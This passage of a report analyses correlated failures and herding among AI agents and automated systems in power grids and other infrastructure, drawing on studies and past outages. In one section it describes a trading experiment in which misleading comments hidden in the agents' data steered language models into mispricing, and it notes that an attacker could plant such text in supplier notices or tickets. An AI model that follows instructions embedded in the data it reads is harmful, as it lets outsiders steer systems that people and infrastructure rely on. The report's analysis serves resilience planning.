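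- On rough numerical estimates by small models, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from one model and 0.59 between different models. By the usual formula, averaging two different models is then worth 1.26 independent ones, against 1.05 for asking one model twice.
- In forecasting, older models from three vendors had an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters typically have 0.1 to 0.3, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026).
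- The main exception is *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), where the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of just 0.12 over 62 tasks, while the weaker models averaged 0.90 with each other.

Some of the variation comes from measurement. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six labs on 41 questions and found a correlation of 0.43, which fell to 0.21 after regrading. If a grader wrongly marks down a correct answer, it does so for every model that gave that answer, so the models appear to share an error.

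Correlations between pairs also don't show how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 language models from 21 providers on competition maths. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the share that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The gap was absent for pairs and grew with the number of language models. Chen explains it with a common shock that makes every language model fail together, the same idea as the beta factor.

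Chen's figures also allow a crude comparison with β. The best model got 16.4% of the maths problems wrong, so in about a third of its failures every other model failed too. In a test of 18 models on programming problems, the share was 45%, but this is based on only five shared failures. At least one model got each multiple-choice science question right, but when Chen removed the answer options from some of these questions, every model failed on 13% of those. Maths problems are a poor guide to grid commands, but the results suggest 5% could be much too low for difficult, open-ended decisions.

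### One well-tested model or several

Supporters of using a single model can point out that a second one is often worse, and that testing two well takes more work than testing one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best model alone was right 91% of the time. On 98% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting didn't always select the right answer because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. Chen also found that a vote among three models of unequal quality did worse on average than the best of the three.

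The case for diversity is stronger when the models are about equally good. In Chen's tests, three different models of similar quality beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs. They had AI coding agents write the same missile-defence program in three programming languages and ran 48 versions on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent, often because different agents had made the same geometrical mistake. A vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

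More than half of the versions in the same experiment never failed, so an engineer who could pick one of those would not have needed a vote. But all 48 versions had passed a 200-case acceptance test, including one that later failed more than 10,000 times. A single model is a safe choice only if the tests can tell reliable versions from unreliable ones, which is unlikely for a layer whose dangerous errors are rare.

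In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026), Almeida, Gashi and colleagues also found that pairing AI-written programs can improve reliability, especially when the two come from different sources. They counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed, which requires some way to recognise the correct output.

Most of this evidence concerns several models doing the same task. The region's four systems do different jobs, so there is nothing to vote on, and diversity there serves to keep their errors from coinciding. This changes the comparison. Suppose a single model fails with probability 0.01 and always takes all four infrastructures with it. The alternative is four different models that are each less reliable, with a failure probability of 0.015. The four models cause 50% more failures in total, but with β = 0.05 they all fail together only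 0.075% of the time, compared with 1% for the single model. Four models are then the better choice if losing all four infrastructures at once is more than about six times as bad as losing one. If β is 0.5, it has to be 12 times as bad. (These numbers are illustrative.)

For hospitals that can't cope with losing power and phones together, even 12 seems a low threshold. The case for diversity is stronger still for failures unrelated to a model's judgement, such as a vendor outage or a faulty update. The studies of shared mistakes don't measure these failures, and a second vendor should protect against most of them if it uses a different cloud region and login service.

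If the region does choose several models, it should choose them by how little their failures overlap. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the model it checked than a checker from the same family did. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed text from 38 models and measured how much structure each pair had in common. After correction for chance, the least similar pairs shared about half as many failures as the most similar pairs. The link was fairly weak, so the region could use this measure to shortlist models but would still need to test directly whether they fail together.

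For that test, an assessor can run the candidate models on the same simulated disturbances and divide the observed rate of joint failures by the rate expected if failures were independent, as Ghanem proposes. If two models each fail 1% of the time, 10,000 disturbances should produce about one joint failure under independence and about 20 in the example with hard situations, which is enough to distinguish the two cases. Ghanem adds that checks without a learned model, such as fixed rules or formal proofs, can restore independence for the faults they cover. An interlock with its own measurements may therefore reduce β more than a second AI vendor would.

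## Testing for synchronised responses to a shared signal

Herding can overload an infrastructure even when the AI systems share no flaw and every one of them gives good advice. Suppose the layer correctly forecasts a storm for Thursday and advises all 600 linked freight depots to fill their fuel tanks on Wednesday. For any one depot, this is the right thing to do. But if the region's fuel terminal can serve only 200 depots a day, 400 will meet the storm without full tanks. If the layer had sent 200 depots on each of the three days before the storm, all 600 would have been ready. (The numbers are illustrative.)

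The best choice for each depot depends on how many others make the same choice. A log that scores each command separately would show 600 correct recommendations. The tests for wrong commands would therefore miss the problem, so an assessor has to test the agents together.

### A million buyers waiting for a low price

Electricity prices that vary with supply are meant to smooth demand by encouraging customers to run flexible appliances when power is cheap. Krause, Börries and Bornholdt (2013) tested this idea in *Econophysics of adaptive power markets*, using a simulated market with a million agents and ten million time steps.

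Each agent has a maximum price it will accept. When the market price is at or below that maximum, the agent uses one unit of electricity, for example to run a washing machine. Its maximum then drops to a random lower value because it needs less power. In each time step when the agent doesn't use electricity, there is a 0.1% chance that its need grows and its maximum rises. The agents don't communicate, but they all see the same market price, which averages 1.

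In an average time step, 979 of the million agents bought power. The price fell below 0.5 in only 0.14% of time steps, but those steps accounted for 16% of all demand. Demand in them was therefore about 114 times the average, with more than 100,000 agents buying at once. The agents benefited from waiting, paying an average price of 0.65.

The peaks occur because agents with unmet needs accumulate while the price is high, and one dip is then low enough for many of them at once. A second dip soon afterwards has less effect because few agents are still waiting. Krause and colleagues got similar results when they made the price fluctuations 70% smaller and when they used past values of the Dow Jones index as the price.

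The model exaggerates peaks in demand because its price never responds to them. In a real market, a rush of buyers would push the price up, though perhaps too late to stop those who had already started. The model also leaves out demand that can't be moved to another time, such as lighting. Even so, if flexible demand averaged only 1% of the total (an illustrative figure), a peak of 114 times that average would more than double total demand.

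### Devices that correct the same error

Agents can also herd when their only goal is to stabilise the grid. *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?* (Nardelli and Kühnlenz, 2017) simulated appliances that postpone their next cycle when the voltage falls below 98% of normal. After a sudden drop, they all postponed together and the voltage shot up. They then switched on together, which caused a deeper drop than the first. The swings continued after the original disturbance ended.

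A short calculation shows when such swings grow (it is an illustration, not a published result). Suppose the grid has an imbalance x between supply and demand, and N devices each respond by correcting a share s of it. After one round, the imbalance is

x(t+1) = x(t) − N·s·x(t) = (1 − Ns)·x(t)

If Ns is 1, the devices remove the imbalance exactly. Between 1 and 2, they overshoot, but each swing is smaller than the last. Above 2, each swing is larger.

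Take s = 0.5% and an initial shortage of 100 MW:

| Devices | Ns | Imbalance in the next three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 300 | 1.5 | −50, +25, −12.5 |
| 600 | 3 | −200, +400, −800 |

A pilot with 300 devices would look stable, but the same software on 600 would double the imbalance every round. An assessor therefore shouldn't rely on a successful pilot unless someone has also simulated the full number of devices. Real devices have limited power, so the swings would eventually stop growing, but by then protective equipment might have disconnected part of the grid.

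Nardelli and Kühnlenz describe two remedies. A central controller can give each appliance its own time slot, or each appliance can randomise its response by acting only with a certain probability or after a random delay. They simulated the random version, and it stabilised the voltage when they chose the settings well. In the calculation, if each of the 600 devices responds with a probability of one third, the average response equals that of 200 devices.

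They also simulated washing machines that wait for a low price, as in the market of Krause and colleagues. Voltage drops were much smaller when each machine checked the local voltage before starting. The check helps because the voltage, unlike the price, gives information about how many other machines have just switched on.

### Electric car chargers

Britain already regulates a synchronised response of this kind. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* define peak hours as 8am to 11am and 4pm to 10pm on weekdays. If drivers set their chargers to avoid these hours, many chargers could start at exactly 10pm. As an illustration, a million 7 kW chargers starting together would add 7 GW of demand.

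The same regulations therefore require a random delay. By default it lasts up to 600 seconds, and each charger draws a new delay, to the nearest second, whenever charging would start or its rate would change. With starts spread evenly over ten minutes, demand rises by 7,000/600, or about 12 MW a second. About 1,667 chargers start in an average second, and random variation typically changes that number by only about 41, or 0.3 MW.

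The delay gives generators time to respond, but it doesn't reduce the final load, which is still 7 GW after ten minutes. To reduce total demand during the signal, the delay also has to be long compared with the signal. If a low price lasts an hour and all chargers start in the first ten minutes, total demand over the hour is almost the same as without the delay.

Owners can cancel the delay, and it doesn't apply while a charger is providing certain demand-response services to the grid. Such services may need a fast reaction, but a shared layer that provided them would have to stagger the chargers itself. The regulations also require that the maximum delay can be changed remotely, up to at least 1,800 seconds, which helps if ten minutes turns out to be too short. However, one mistaken command from a layer with access to that setting might remove the protection from every charger.

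### The 50.2 Hz problem

Germany had a similar problem with solar panels. European grids run at 50 Hz, and the frequency rises when supply exceeds demand. Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, traces the problem to requirements from 2005 and 2006, when solar power was negligible. They required generators on the low-voltage network to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz.

The rule made sense for a single installation, because disconnecting a generator reduces surplus power and protects people working on a section of the network cut off from the main grid. But ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, warned in 2013 that using the same frequency threshold for many units could endanger the whole interconnected system.

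By then, about 9 GW of solar power could have shut down at once on a sunny day, while the European grid's balancing reserve could handle up to 3 GW, according to *Grid-related ancillary services*, by Germany's economics ministry (BMWi). A modest surplus could therefore have turned into a severe shortage. As in the calculation with 300 and 600 devices, the rule for each installation had stayed the same while the number of installations grew.

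The government responded in July 2012 with an ordinance, the *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012). Where possible, network operators had to adjust the inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises. They had to set the remaining inverters to disconnect at one of 16 frequencies between 50.25 and 51.00 Hz, spread evenly over the affected capacity. As an illustration, if all 9 GW had used this option, each step would have disconnected about 0.56 GW, well within the reserve. Inverters also have to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting, which keeps them from switching on and off repeatedly.

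The change was cheap but slow. *System Stability Regulation*, a page by the German transmission grid operators, reports that 193,717 inverters had been converted by the end of September 2013. The costs reported up to October averaged about €66 per inverter. The operators had to send a qualified person to every installation, and by August 2014 only about half of some 400,000 affected systems had the new settings, according to pv magazine (2014). Software can change settings much faster, which would make a shared layer easier to correct. But a single update could also give many devices the same threshold, a change that would otherwise take several years.

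One synchronised response could also trigger another. If millions of chargers stopped at once, the frequency would rise, and any generators that still shared a cut-off frequency could disconnect together. It therefore matters that the British delay applies to reductions in charging as well as starts.

### Language models that read the same news

The agents in these examples follow fixed rules, and language models might vary more in their behaviour. The best test of this so far is a simulation of financial markets in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026).

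Seven language models each made decisions in the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between the asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. Each decision was then split into two parts. One part responds to the gap and pushes the price towards the true value. The other is whatever remains, such as a reaction to the trend or to an analyst's wording.

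If these remainders were independent, they would cancel out in a large group. Suppose instead that each has a variance of σ² and that any two agents' remainders have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the average over N agents is then

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as the group grows. The second is a floor, like the one that a shared shock creates in the model of Nagaraj and Lee. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor, ρσ², of 0.010. These two values imply the following:

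| Agents | Variance of the average, if independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

Even with a million agents, the standard deviation of their average decision would be about 70% of that for a single agent's decision.

Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. Depending on the measure of capability, a model's general ability and provider together explained 48% or 58% of the variation between pairs. Pairs from the same provider weren't significantly more alike than others, but only about three of the 21 pairs shared a provider, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that accuracy affects shared mistakes more than the provider does. The models were small or mid-sized, such as Claude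 Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the trend continues, the strongest models of late 2026 would be more alike, but nobody seems to have tested this in the same way.

Correlation was not always harmful. In the second experiment, Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. For all three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced more of the traders who bought and sold at random.

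The result reversed when the agents shared misleading information. In every round, each agent received eight comments claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as when only random traders did. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral and mixed.

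The misleading comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily models follow instructions hidden in their data. This may make the experiment more relevant to infrastructure, since an attacker could plant such text in a supplier notice or an incident ticket. It is less informative about honest mistakes, where sources would rarely all agree. Volatility also rose with the share of language models when the comments were neutral, though less sharply for two of the three models. A grid operator might care more about this volatility than about the average error, because peaks trip power lines.

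### Copying other agents

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They repeated an experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London had traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader could see earlier traders' decisions and received a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Herding here means ignoring the private signal and following the majority.

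Four language models based their decisions on their private signal 61% to 97% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models disregarded their private signal in response to earlier trades in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When they did, they mostly traded against the majority. They still tended not to herd even when Hansen and Lee told them when herding would be profitable.

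The two studies measure different kinds of herding, so their results are compatible. Hansen and Lee tested whether agents copy each other, but gave the agents different private signals, which are a reason to act differently. Ross and colleagues gave all agents the same information. Agents that never copy anyone can still act in unison if they all read the same forecast. Hansen and Lee state that they did not study the effects of many traders using the same model.

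Hansen and Lee's models were also much older than those in use in late 2026, and their good behaviour seems to have been fragile. The models did well when green stood for a good signal and red for a bad one, but very few of their responses were rational when Hansen and Lee swapped the colours. *Machine Spirits* (2026), another study of language models in asset markets, is more pessimistic. It concludes that such agents may increase volatility and that it is hard to predict whether a price bubble will form.

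The shared signal is probably the more relevant risk for the region, because the region's depots and substations would get most of their information from the same layer. They would have few private signals to rely on.

### Accurate information and limited capacity

In Ross and colleagues' market, agents with sound information helped by acting alike, because the price needed to move in one direction. Infrastructure often has limited capacity, so even a correct signal can cause harm if agents all respond to it in the same way. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, using 16 agents that each had one job to complete on one of two servers. Server A could handle six jobs per round and server B could handle two.

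When the agents could see how many requests each server had received, they moved as a group. In each of the 12 runs with one OpenAI model, all 16 agents first chose server A. The ten that A rejected all went to server B, and the eight that were left all went back to A. When the counts were hidden, the rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the group finished sooner.

In another test, server A had just recovered from an outage, but the status report still listed it as unavailable. Nine jobs remained for the last round, and servers A and B could together complete eight. Ezaki and colleagues showed every agent a record of a successful request to A. In all 24 runs where Claude Haiku 5.5 was told that a recovered server stays available, all nine agents chose A, so six jobs succeeded in each run and B received none.

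The shared record still did more good than harm. It reduced missed deadlines from 30% to 19% for Haiku, because without it few agents tried the recovered server. If the agents had also spread over both servers, 6% of jobs would have missed the deadline. Withholding information from agents to prevent herding can therefore cause more missed deadlines than the herding does.

A better remedy was to give each agent in a group a different number. Ezaki and colleagues added the number to the agent's instructions without explaining its purpose. Giving the whole group the same number didn't help. With different numbers, agents based on two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, spread out over the servers and completed more jobs. The overall share of agents choosing each server barely changed, so the gain came from agents in the same group making different choices.

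### When one coordinator cures herding and when it causes it

A single coordinator can solve this problem directly by telling seven agents to use A and two to use B. Whether a shared layer does so depends on the kind of message it sends. Suppose the region's grid is short of 100 MW and the layer can reach 600 batteries that supply 1 MW each (illustrative):

| Message from the layer | Batteries that respond | Result |
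|---|---|---|
| "There is a shortage," to all | 600 | Surplus of 500 MW |
| "Discharge now," to 100 chosen batteries | 100 | Balance |
| "Discharge with probability 1/6," to all | Usually 82 to 118 | Within about 18 MW of balance |
| "Discharge now," to 500 batteries, after misreading the shortage as 500 MW | 500 | Surplus of 400 MW |

In the first row, the layer causes herding by sending an accurate alarm to every recipient. In the second, it prevents herding by assigning different tasks, which requires data on the size of the shortage, a record of the commands already sent, and a connection to batteries that will carry them out. The approach in the third row comes close to the same result with much less central planning.

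The last row shows the risk of relying on one coordinator. The batteries are following a command, so this is not herding in the strict sense, but the effect on the grid is similar. If 600 separate controllers each measured the shortage with their own equipment, independent errors would mostly cancel out, but when the layer makes one measurement for all of them, its error is not averaged out. The local voltage check of Nardelli and Kühnlenz would limit the damage here too, because each battery could stop discharging once its own measurements showed a surplus.

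*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides the best comparison of one coordinator with many agents. It tested up to five language models in four simulated settings where several users share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Either one agent served all users, or each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other.

The coordinator did better overall in every setting. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as a share of the best possible outcome:

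| Setting | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes before a deadline | 92% | 81% |

In a third setting, where personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, the coordinator fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

This is good evidence for coordination, but not specifically for a cure for herding, because the teams mostly failed in other ways. Many agents did nothing, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to 16. Other agents overrode each other's decisions or placed a group order before reading their messages. A test for synchronised action should therefore also check for synchronised inaction, such as every operator's agent leaving a problem for the others to solve.

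A full coordinator was often unnecessary. Adding a team leader, while each user kept their own agent, improved results relative to the computing budget at every team size. When the leader was told to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the coordinator. In the clinic, clearer rules for every agent raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The region could get much of the benefit if its separate operators agreed on priorities. But leaders helped less in the largest teams, and none of these settings had more than 52 agents, while the layer would serve 2,400 nodes.

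A coordinator that normally prevents herding can also cause it when it fails. The region's grid can run for 30 minutes without the layer. If each of the 600 linked power nodes switches to its local default exactly 30 minutes after the last instruction, they will all change their behaviour at once, and may do so again when the layer comes back. Operators can avoid this by giving each node a slightly different timer, much as the German ordinance gave inverters different cut-off frequencies.

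Herding can also occur between neighbouring coordination layers. Suppose the grid is short of 100 MW, and two layers with access to it each call on 100 batteries to cover the shortfall. Either response alone would be correct, but together they create a surplus of 100 MW. A layer can prevent herding only among the agents it controls, so the dependency record should list other large systems that respond to the same prices, forecasts or alarms.

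### Running the test

An assessor can first check each signal that reaches many nodes without a simulation, by multiplying the number of nodes by the largest response of each and comparing the total with the available reserve or capacity. For the batteries, the total is 600 MW against a shortage of 100 MW, so a general alarm would be dangerous. If it would be harmless for all nodes to respond fully at once, the signal needs no further testing.

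For the remaining signals, the supplier should simulate the full number of nodes with the software that will run on them. The simulation should include a correct signal, a false one, a delayed one, and the loss and return of the layer. It should also include how the nodes' actions affect the next signal, because without that feedback it would not reproduce growing swings like those in the appliance model.

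The assessor needs to compare the results with what independent nodes would do. As an illustration, if each of 600 nodes acts once at a random time within an hour, an average minute has ten actions, and the busiest minute usually has fewer than 20. If 200 nodes act in the same minute after a forecast, they are responding together. The assessor can repeat the test with random delays, different thresholds or individual assignments to see how far the peak falls. If the software uses random delays, the assessor should check that the delays differ between nodes, because 600 copies that start from the same random seed would all wait the same number of seconds.

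## Checking the predictions against real outages

A simulation contains only the mechanisms its designers put in, so an assessor should also compare the models with past outages. A few large outages can show that a model is missing a mechanism, though they are too few to show how common each mechanism is.

### Italy, September 2003

The blackout of September 28, 2003 began with a Swiss power line, according to the official investigation by UCTE, the association of grid operators that preceded ENTSO-E. At 3:01 a.m. the line arced to a tree and tripped, and its load moved to a second Swiss line. Ten minutes later, Swiss operators phoned Italy and asked for a 300 MW cut in imports, which was too little. At 3:25 the second line sagged into a tree as well, and the remaining lines into Italy tripped within seconds.

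Italy had been importing about a quarter of its electricity. Automatic load shedding started, but many Italian power stations also tripped, and the grid collapsed two and a half minutes after it separated from the rest of Europe. More than 55 million people lost power, some for about 18 hours.

Researchers disagree about the role of telecoms. Buldyrev and colleagues, whose two-network model is often linked to this blackout, describe power stations that shut down internet nodes, which then shut down more power stations. The official account explains the collapse without this feedback. Telecom sites also usually have batteries, so two and a half minutes is a short time for such feedback to occur. Telecom failures therefore probably followed the blackout, though they may have slowed the recovery. A timed list of the telecom nodes that failed before 3:28 would settle the question.

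A physical-flow model could have predicted most of this sequence, because the sequence began when one line's load overloaded another. The model would also need the settings at which power stations disconnect to explain why load shedding failed.

The blackout is also evidence that coordination can help. Operators had 24 minutes between the two line failures, and Italy was using about 3,500 MW to pump water into storage reservoirs, which it could have stopped with little disruption. A coordination layer with data from both grids might have requested that instead of a 300 MW reduction. However, a better procedure between the two control rooms could have done the same.

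### North America, August 2003

Six weeks earlier, on August 14, the alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stalled at 2:14 p.m. without the operators noticing, according to the final report of the US-Canada task force. A backup server later took over the stalled program and failed as well. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees while the operators still believed the grid was in good order. Another major line overloaded and tripped at 4:05, and by 4:13 about 50 million people in the US and Canada had no power.

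The task force blamed FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system, its operators' lack of awareness, untrimmed trees and weak support from regional coordinators. The alarm failure did damage only by keeping people from responding to the other failures.

A physical-flow model can reproduce the cascade after 4:05. To reproduce the two hours before it, the model must also allow the control centre to fail without its operators noticing. The three states described earlier for a controlled node also leave out this kind of failure, because they assume that an uncontrolled node switches to its fallback. FirstEnergy's fallback was staff who could check readings by other means, but they had no reason to start checking. A shared layer should therefore send a regular signal that its data is fresh, and equipment should treat a missing signal as a loss of control.

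The task force estimated that cutting 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 could have prevented the cascade. That is about 2% of the 61,800 MW that customers eventually lost. This supports the claim that early action has large benefits, although working alarms might have been enough to prompt that action.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. According to its root-cause analysis, the update relied on 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20. The program read memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already affected 8.5 million computers. On many of them, someone had to delete a file by hand.

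A faulty CrowdStrike update caused failures at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres on the same day. The update crashed each computer directly, and no crash caused another, so isolating the infrastructures from each other would not have helped. The beta-factor method, which models failures with a shared cause, describes this outage well. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the roughly 8.5 million affected computers and waited for the result, about 85,000 would have crashed.

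Less than 1% of Windows computers were affected, but many of those did important work in large organisations, so anyone who judged the risk by that share would have badly underestimated it. The coupling fraction q has the same weakness because it counts minor and vital nodes equally.

Some of the disruption spread after the crash. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and was still cancelling them long after most other airlines had recovered. It said its crew-tracking software could not keep up with the changes. To match both the crash and the recovery, a model would need to include a common-mode failure and a limit on how much work each system can handle.

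### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025 is the clearest failure for the simpler models of power grids. A panel of 49 experts investigated it, led by two from operators that the blackout had not affected. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives this sequence, with the time of the full blackout from Digital Substation, a trade publication:

| Time | Event |
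|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:29 | Full blackout |

This was the first European blackout of its size caused by excessive voltage. Generators help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power. When some disconnected, the voltage rose and protection systems disconnected more. The panel found no single root cause. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, and Spain's higher limit left little margin below the level at which generators disconnect. Many solar and wind plants did not adjust to the voltage, and some conventional plants gave less support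 than the rules required. Staff had to manually switch on other equipment that absorbs reactive power. At 12:32 about 58% of that equipment's capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

Automatic load shedding started in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Shedding load can raise the voltage, because lightly loaded lines absorb less reactive power. Earlier that day, operators had used a standard procedure to calm oscillations on the grid. It worked, but it also reduced the load on some lines and raised the voltage, though still within the permitted range.

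The Polish grid experiment could not have predicted this blackout. Its simplified equations assume constant voltage, and its control centre can only cut load and generation. A controller trained in such a simulator might respond to high voltage with exactly the wrong action. To predict the blackout, a model would need the full alternating-current equations, the way each generator controls voltage, and the settings at which it disconnects. The panel found that many of those settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs, so a model that used the official values would also have been wrong.

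Digital Substation reports that every operator had calculated that morning that the grid was N−1 secure, so it could lose any one component and keep operating. N−1 security gave little protection once many generators responded to the same voltage, much as German solar panels could have responded together at 50.2 Hz. Human approval would have been useless after the first disconnection, because the AC links to the rest of Europe were gone 24 seconds later. Power Peak Digest reports that restoring the whole transmission grid took until 00:22 in Portugal and 04:00 in Spain.

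### Amazon, October 2025

Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025 comes closest to the failure of a shared layer, because automation managed a service that many others depended on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the system that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database. In that system, one program writes plans for where to send traffic, and three independent copies of a second program apply them.

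On the night of October 19, one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but that check was out of date by the time it applied the plan, so it overwrote a newer one. Another copy then deleted the slow copy's plan as obsolete, which left the database's regional address empty. None of the three copies could repair it.

Having three copies gave no protection against this fault, because it arose from how the copies interacted. The replication models treat each copy as an independent support, so they would have predicted a very reliable service.

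Engineers restored the address after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the whole disruption lasted 14 and a half hours. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the affected services. Two further failures explain most of the delay:

- The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to re-establish it with all of them at once. Requests expired before the system could finish them, and the retries joined the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this and had to limit incoming work and restart machines.
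- Automatic health checks tested new virtual servers before their network connections were ready. Results switched between healthy and failing, and the software removed working capacity from service. Errors subsided after engineers turned off this automatic response.

The first of these shows why operators should reconnect nodes to a layer gradually. As an illustration, suppose a layer can reconnect ten nodes a minute and each request expires after 30 minutes. If all 2,400 linked nodes in the example region send requests at once, the layer can reconnect only 300 before the remaining requests expire. The static network models have no queues, so they would not have predicted these expired requests.

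The second was a wrong command rather than a loss of control. Customer support had a similar problem. AWS had designed its support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the outage it responded with invalid answers, so the site blocked legitimate users. Virtual servers that were already running kept working normally, which is what a good fallback should achieve when control is lost.

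The outage also prevented some customers of Redshift, a data service, from running queries in any AWS region, because the software relied on a login function in Virginia. A dependency record that listed only the region hosting each product would not have shown that reliance. As one of its remedies, AWS is limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, much like the cap on how many nodes one instruction may change.

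### The cluster of November 2026

Five large US organisations had serious outages between November 12 and 17, 2026. Most of the details and causes below come from Lichtenberg's *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (2026), ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) and Matishak's *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (2026).

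| Date | Organisation | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 12 | Microsoft | Email and workplace tools, for nearly 24 hours | Bug from July, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity |
| Nov. 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Air traffic communications and radar feeds | Faulty router installation (preliminary) |
| Nov. 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Online banking and payments, for hours | Software bug |
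| Nov. 17 | Apple | Apple Pay, App Store and iCloud, for some users | Internal update |
| Nov. 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified internal network, for three days | Patches to the programming language PHP |

The FAA's failure had the largest visible effects. Instability spread to 17 of its 22 en route control centres at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). The disruption affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026).

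Explanations of the FAA outage have since changed. On November 30 the contractor L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch from copper to fibre had made worse. The next day the head of the FAA told Congress that the preliminary root cause was a "bad installation" in which a fault in the main fibre line had kept a new router from configuring itself, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). Burke (2026) reports in *L3Harris Technologies* that the supplier, HPE, says its device performed exactly as configured.

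All sides agree that messages flooded the network. There were 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which was enough to destabilise old equipment. In a topological model, losing one remote router would do little harm if the network had other routes. A useful model would need some nodes that send too much traffic and others that fail under it.

Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told the House on November 18 that the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). The administration said there was "zero" indication of a connection (Associated Press, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

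Two days earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI", meaning "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. His source was an unnamed industry contact who theorized that programs that write and repair code could overwhelm systems that couldn't keep up. Lichtenberg notes that Mullin also called the incidents "all individually unrelated" in the same interview.

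These positions can be partly reconciled. AI could make outages more frequent by leading organisations to change their software more often, even if no outage caused another. Matishak (2026) reports in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* that officials at the same House hearing mentioned AI capabilities, ageing infrastructure and increased patching.

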